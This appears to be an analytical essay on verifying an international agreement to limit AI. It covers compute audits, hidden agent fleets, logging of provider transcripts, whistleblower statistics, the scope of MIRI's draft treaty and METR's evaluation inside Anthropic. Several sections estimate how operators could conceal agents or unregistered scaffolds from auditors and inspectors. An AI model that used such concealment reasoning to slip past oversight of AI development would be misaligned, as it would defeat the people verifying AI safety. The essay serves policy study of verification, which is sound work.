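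1 − 0.99995^60,000 = 0.95
```

The draft describes automatic screening of millions of jobs a day, so 60,000 checks would be feasible. But the 95% chance applies only if the taps recorded all the traffic and the checking program can recognise the unregistered scaffold. The chance is zero if the scaffold runs on chips without taps.

A failed check would not prove cheating, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit in a computer's memory and change the hash. The draft recommends testing the system to learn what causes false alarms, and agreeing in advance on a series of increasingly detailed investigations. The equipment should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These are design goals for a system that nobody has built, and the draft invites experts to point out its mistakes.

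### Large fleets and a few copies

If an operator declares its agents, an auditor can find their work in the log, even if there are only a few. If the operator hides them, their computing use has to fit within the part of the total that the auditor cannot explain. The auditor can roughly estimate how many would fit from the number of tokens agents use.

An agent that worked around the clock, using 2 million tokens per 50-minute repair, would use about 58 million tokens a day, close to the 57 million average in Hausfather's log. Under the same assumptions about the model and the chips, it would need two thirds of an H100, or about a tenth of one if the provider caches the history.

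| Agents working around the clock | H100s needed | Share of a site with 1,000 H100s | Share of a company with a million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1–7 | 0.1–0.7% | less than 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 90–670 | 9–67% | 0.01–0.07% |
| 100,000 | 9,000–67,000 | more than the site has | 0.9–7% |
| 1,000,000 | 90,000–670,000 | more than the site has | 9–67% |

An auditor with a 6% margin of error would miss ten hidden agents at either the small site or the large company. The auditor would notice a thousand at the small site but not at the large company, where 6% of the chips is 60,000, enough to run between 90,000 and 660,000 agents. A very large company could therefore hide a fleet that an auditor would notice almost anywhere else.

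Even a single agent needs enough chips to hold its model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs at least 13 H100s. That is below the draft treaty's registration threshold of 16.

Some dangerous uses, such as a very large disinformation campaign, might need many copies of an agent, but a break-in at one company might need only a few. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that network taps or security features built into chips might make it possible to monitor even such small deployments. The developer would encrypt every copy of the model's weights so that only monitored chips could decrypt them and run the model. This would not work for models whose weights are already public.

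### Personal computers and commercial services

Small models with public weights, such as those tested with Mingbird, can run on a laptop without creating a record that an inspector could request. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* deliberately leaves private computers out of its scheme. It also expects violations to become easier as chips improve and algorithms need less computation to reach the same ability. It argues that verification could oversee the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences, but could not hold back a given ability indefinitely.

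People who use a model through a commercial service do leave a record with the provider, but the scaffold tests would be a tiny part of a large provider's traffic. According to the newsletter article *The Compute Crunch*, customers' programs were using about 15 billion tokens a minute through OpenAI's service by April 2026. The whole month of tests, at 128 billion tokens, would equal less than nine minutes of that traffic.

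The bill might not look unusual either. Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR used $400,000 worth of tokens on a single investigation into a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. The scaffold tests would cost $72,000 in chip time at $2 per H100-hour, though a commercial provider might charge more. A provider would know that a customer was using agents heavily, but heavy use has many legitimate purposes.

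The provider could learn more from transcripts than from billing records. Every call includes the scaffold's system prompt and tool definitions, so the provider could compare a customer's prompts from week to week and see whether the customer reran the same test tasks with each new version. It would not receive the control code, such as the rules for retrying a failed command or choosing among several answers, though it might infer some of those rules from the pattern of calls.

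Under Dean and Larsen's log, such tests count as serving customers, so a company under a research limit could do its research with another company's models, as Lifland warns. Dean and Larsen are especially worried about companies using outside compute or misclassifying research, because both can happen without any intent to deceive. They want each report to state explicitly that the company does neither. Under an international agreement, the customer and the provider may be in different countries, so one country's inspectors would need records held in another.

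### The privacy cost of transcripts

Storing the transcripts would be fairly cheap. At four bytes per token, 15 billion tokens a minute come to about 86 terabytes a day, and much of that is repeated history that the provider could store only once. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the added cost and delay should also be small.

The greater risk is to users, whose transcripts may contain medical questions, legal advice or a company's unpublished source code. If a provider keeps the transcripts for an auditor, thieves could steal them and a government could demand them for other purposes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that careless verification could expose secrets and concentrate information and power.

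Some customers have contracts under which the provider retains none of their text. To comply with these contracts, Dean and Larsen's log would omit these customers' transcripts but still record the access key, the model and the number of tokens. An auditor could then see that a customer had used a billion tokens, but not whether an agent had used them to test scaffolds or check invoices.

The low-trust draft protects users from foreign inspectors, because confidential data never leaves the monitored site, even in encrypted form. It protects them less from the operator or their own government, since the operator must keep readable records for as long as inspectors may ask for them. Keeping records longer gives inspectors more time to find a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that states could save programs securely and analyse them again when detection methods improve,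 which might deter some cheating. If states did the same with transcripts, users would be at risk of exposure for longer.

For checks on scaffolds, a provider could keep the system prompt and tool definitions, which seldom contain personal information, and delete users' messages after a few days. An auditor could then still notice that a company's scaffold had changed, but could no longer replay old sessions or recognise a set of test tasks.

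## Whistleblowers, interviews and limits on research

Logs and network taps miss a scaffold that a developer writes on a laptop and tests on unmonitored chips, but the people who did the work know about it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three ways to learn from them: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. All three rely on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret. They need little new technology, so states could probably start using them sooner than sealed computers or network taps.

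### How staff would report a violation

Inspectors first need a safe way to talk to staff. Encrypted messages don't protect someone whose computer the state has tampered with, or whose desk is in view of a camera. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person visits. The inspected state would send its relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors guard. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that nobody outside could tell who had reported something.

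A state might keep the people who know most out of interviews, or send impostors. Inspectors could search publications and social media for people the state left out, test whether interviewees know what their jobs require, and check that the headcount is normal for such a project. An impostor could also report the deception.

Employees can help even if they don't know of any violation. The state would load its declarations onto a computer in a supervised room, and an employee would read the parts about their own work. A representative of each side would be present, but neither could see the screen. The inspectors would take away only a hash, to confirm that the employee had read the same declaration the inspectors received. The employee could then tell them whether it was accurate.

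This check would suit scaffolds if developers had to register them. An engineer working on an unregistered one could report it without having to judge whether the work is legal or how capable the agent has become.

Payment can encourage people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines their information helps to collect, and awarded $600 million in 2023. To discourage false accusations, inspectors could pay only for reports they had confirmed independently. Both sides would agree in advance on what a whistleblower may disclose. Baker and colleagues would let whistleblowers describe the violation and provide information for investigating it, but not share copies of models, data or code.

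In an interview, an employee may accidentally reveal a violation. For example, two engineers who have agreed on a cover story might give different dates for the same project. More reliable lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

National intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers without the target state's consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from these agencies rather than from its own work. States with weaker agencies would have to rely on a stronger state that had its own reasons to look.

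### How many people know

If each person who knows about a violation reports it with the same probability, and all of them decide independently, the chance of at least one report is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n

p = probability that each person reports
n = number of people who know

p = 0.02, n = 200:   1 − 0.98^200 = 0.98
p = 0.02, n = 5:     1 − 0.98^5   = 0.10
```

Nobody knows the true value of p, so the table gives results for three possible values.

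| People who know | p = 0.5% | p = 2% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 10% | 41% |
| 20 | 10% | 33% | 88% |
| 200 | 63% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Large AI projects are at the bottom of this table or below it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. Builders, guards, chip suppliers and finance staff could also report a secret data centre. MIRI thinks a secret training run spread over many small sites would very probably be discovered, partly because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites.

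A company can build a scaffold without any of these people. If each engineer has a 2% chance of reporting the work, the team of twenty in the earlier example has a 33% chance of producing at least one report, and a team of five has a 10% chance. Even fewer people may understand that the work is forbidden. One engineer might write code that summarises an agent's history and another might improve its error handling, while only their manager knows that the company never declared the result.

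More people know about a scaffold once the developer puts it to use. If 200 employees work with an undeclared agent every day, any of them could notice that it is missing from the declaration. A scaffold is therefore easiest to keep secret while few people work with it, but a small team could still use it for a few harmful operations.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because colleagues share an employer, a government and often a view of whether the work is right. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the whole group is too loyal or too frightened for anyone to report, and that otherwise each person has a 4% chance of reporting. Each person's overall chance is still 2%, but the chance of at least one report among 200 people falls from 98% to 50%. Among five people it barely changes, from 10% to 9%. The Soviet biological weapons programme had tens of thousands of staff and stayed unproven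 for more than fifteen years, which would be practically impossible if each of them had an independent 2% chance of exposing it.

A state can also choose its staff for loyalty and divide the work so that few people see all of it. AI makes this easier, since an engineer with coding agents can do work that once took a team. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to train coding agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove that training, but the people who removed it could also become whistleblowers.

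### What the draft treaty would limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would limit both computing and research. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would run it.

As described earlier, the draft caps training at 10^24 FLOP for new models and 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing ones, with monitoring from 10^22 FLOP. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The drafters later added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes per group to make it harder to spread a large training run over many small unregistered groups.

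They expect inspectors to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and sites with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The month of scaffold tests would use about 50 chips.

Research is limited because better algorithms would gradually make the limits on computing ineffective. The drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report training it.

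The draft therefore restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, training methods that would escape monitoring, and the manufacture and improved design of AI chips. The technical body would classify this research as either controlled, meaning that states must monitor and report it, or prohibited.

### Whether the limits reach scaffolds

A scaffold isn't a training method or a chip, so it fits none of the four categories. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models also excludes anything that doesn't change a trained model's weights, with prompting as its example.

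The drafters' own commentary, however, argues that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable, including advances in the algorithms used in inference. One such algorithm, also common in scaffolds, has a model produce many answers and choose among them. The article on research begins with a general restriction on work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence, and the four categories are only examples of such work.

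On the most natural reading, writing an ordinary scaffold would be legal, but the technical body could restrict research on much better general-purpose ones. Its director could change the boundary immediately in an urgent case. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it.

Each state would first set up an agency to keep in touch with its own researchers, explain the rules and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

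These measures are based on the assumption that relatively few people matter. The draft puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000 and cites a common belief that only hundreds are critical to frontier development. A rule on scaffolds would concern far more people. The draft also cites an estimate of 47 million professional software developers worldwide, and many of them could write a program like mini-SWE-agent.

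If evidence of a violation emerged, the Executive Council could order a challenge inspection, with a limit of 20 a year in each country. The state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. That might stop someone from removing thousands of chips, but an engineer could delete a scaffold or send it elsewhere in seconds. The Executive Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites.

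### Objections to restricting research

Any such rule needs a boundary between permitted and forbidden work. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. The draft leaves the details to a permanent body that would answer researchers' questions and revise the categories, much as a US agency does for nuclear secrets. Researchers could then get an answer before starting a project, but couldn't be sure the rule would stay the same.

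A second objection is that limits on research restrict free inquiry. The drafters themselves call such limits "controversial and normally a bad idea", but defend these as necessary because algorithms can improve suddenly as well as steadily. By one estimate, the transformer, the model design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate.

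They also point to earlier cases in which governments and scientists restricted research. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside the government. In 1979, the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law violates freedom of speech. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed on voluntary limits for experiments with recombinant DNA. Scaffolds are a less promising subject for such limits because several good ones are already public and anyone can improve them without a special laboratory.

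Tracking researchers could also help an authoritarian government. The drafters accept this, but argue that a few people in control of superintelligence would have far more power. That argument will do little to persuade readers who think superintelligence is unlikely or distant.

The hardest problem in limiting research on scaffolds may be the effect on ordinary software work. The draft allows research for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, and is meant to leave other fields almost untouched. But code that helps a hospital's agent recover from a failed command can help any other agent too. A rule broad enough to cover such code would affect a great deal of normal programming. Leaving prompting out of the definition avoids much of that effect but lets developers keep improving agents.

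The drafters rely partly on acting early. They want to stop training before anyone builds a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, because controls on inference would be more intrusive. In August 2025, they wrote that existing models didn't obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much through inference. By late 2026, evaluators had evidence from inside a leading company that AI was speeding up AI research.

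### Evaluators inside the companies

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens.

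METR's access included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also used the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which outsiders normally can't see. METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

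Inside access also let METR compare a public statement with a private one. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but judged that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

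One researcher explained that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried many more ideas. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated that number as very loose evidence. An inspector would probably learn more by asking staff which agents a team uses and when it got them than by asking how much the agents help.

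Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it removed these details because they were confidential and could help its competitors move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers had to trust its judgement on the rest. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

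Redactions had mattered less in earlier reviews. METR (2025) found the redactions in an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from exceptions it noted. Even with access to private material, METR (2026) judged in May that another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. The heavier redactions in November concerned what makes research faster, which competitors would especially like to know. A company might be just as protective of its best scaffold.

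These reviews show that outsiders working inside a company can learn things that public reports leave out. They are a weaker test of whether outsiders could find a hidden project, because the companies invited the evaluators and supplied much of the evidence.

### What would change between rival states

METR's readers can accept a conclusion without seeing all the evidence if they trust METR. A rival government would be less willing to trust an evaluator that the other side had chosen, and would want to send its own inspectors. Those inspectors would see the information that Anthropic removed to avoid helping competitors, and their government might pass it on to its own developers. Sealed computers could protect files, but inspectors would still remember any useful ideas they learned in interviews.

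Whistleblowers would also face greater danger. An employee risks little by talking to METR with the company's permission, but someone who reports a secret state project to foreigners may be charged with treason. The draft treaty would cancel any contract that forbids such reports, prohibit retaliation against whistleblowers and their families, and offer them asylum. But a government that was already breaking the treaty might ignore those promises too, and might not let a whistleblower's family leave.

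The two proposals differ on how private these conversations should be. Baker and colleagues would have staff meet inspectors alone in a building that the inspectors guard. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let the researcher's home state oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. An official in the room might stop a foreign interviewer from asking for trade secrets, but would also discourage honest answers. The draft provides confidential channels for whistleblowers, separate from these interviews. It is more hesitant about rewards, which it warns might look like paying citizens to betray their own countries.

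A government could also use false reports to get inspectors into a rival's laboratories. A visit could settle whether a secret data centre exists, but to check a report about a scaffold, inspectors would need details such as the account that ran the tests, the dates and some of the wording of the prompts. If a monitored service had kept its records, inspectors could search them for those prompts instead of sampling requests at random. If the team had used its own unregistered chips and deleted the files, inspectors might have only one person's word against a government's denial.
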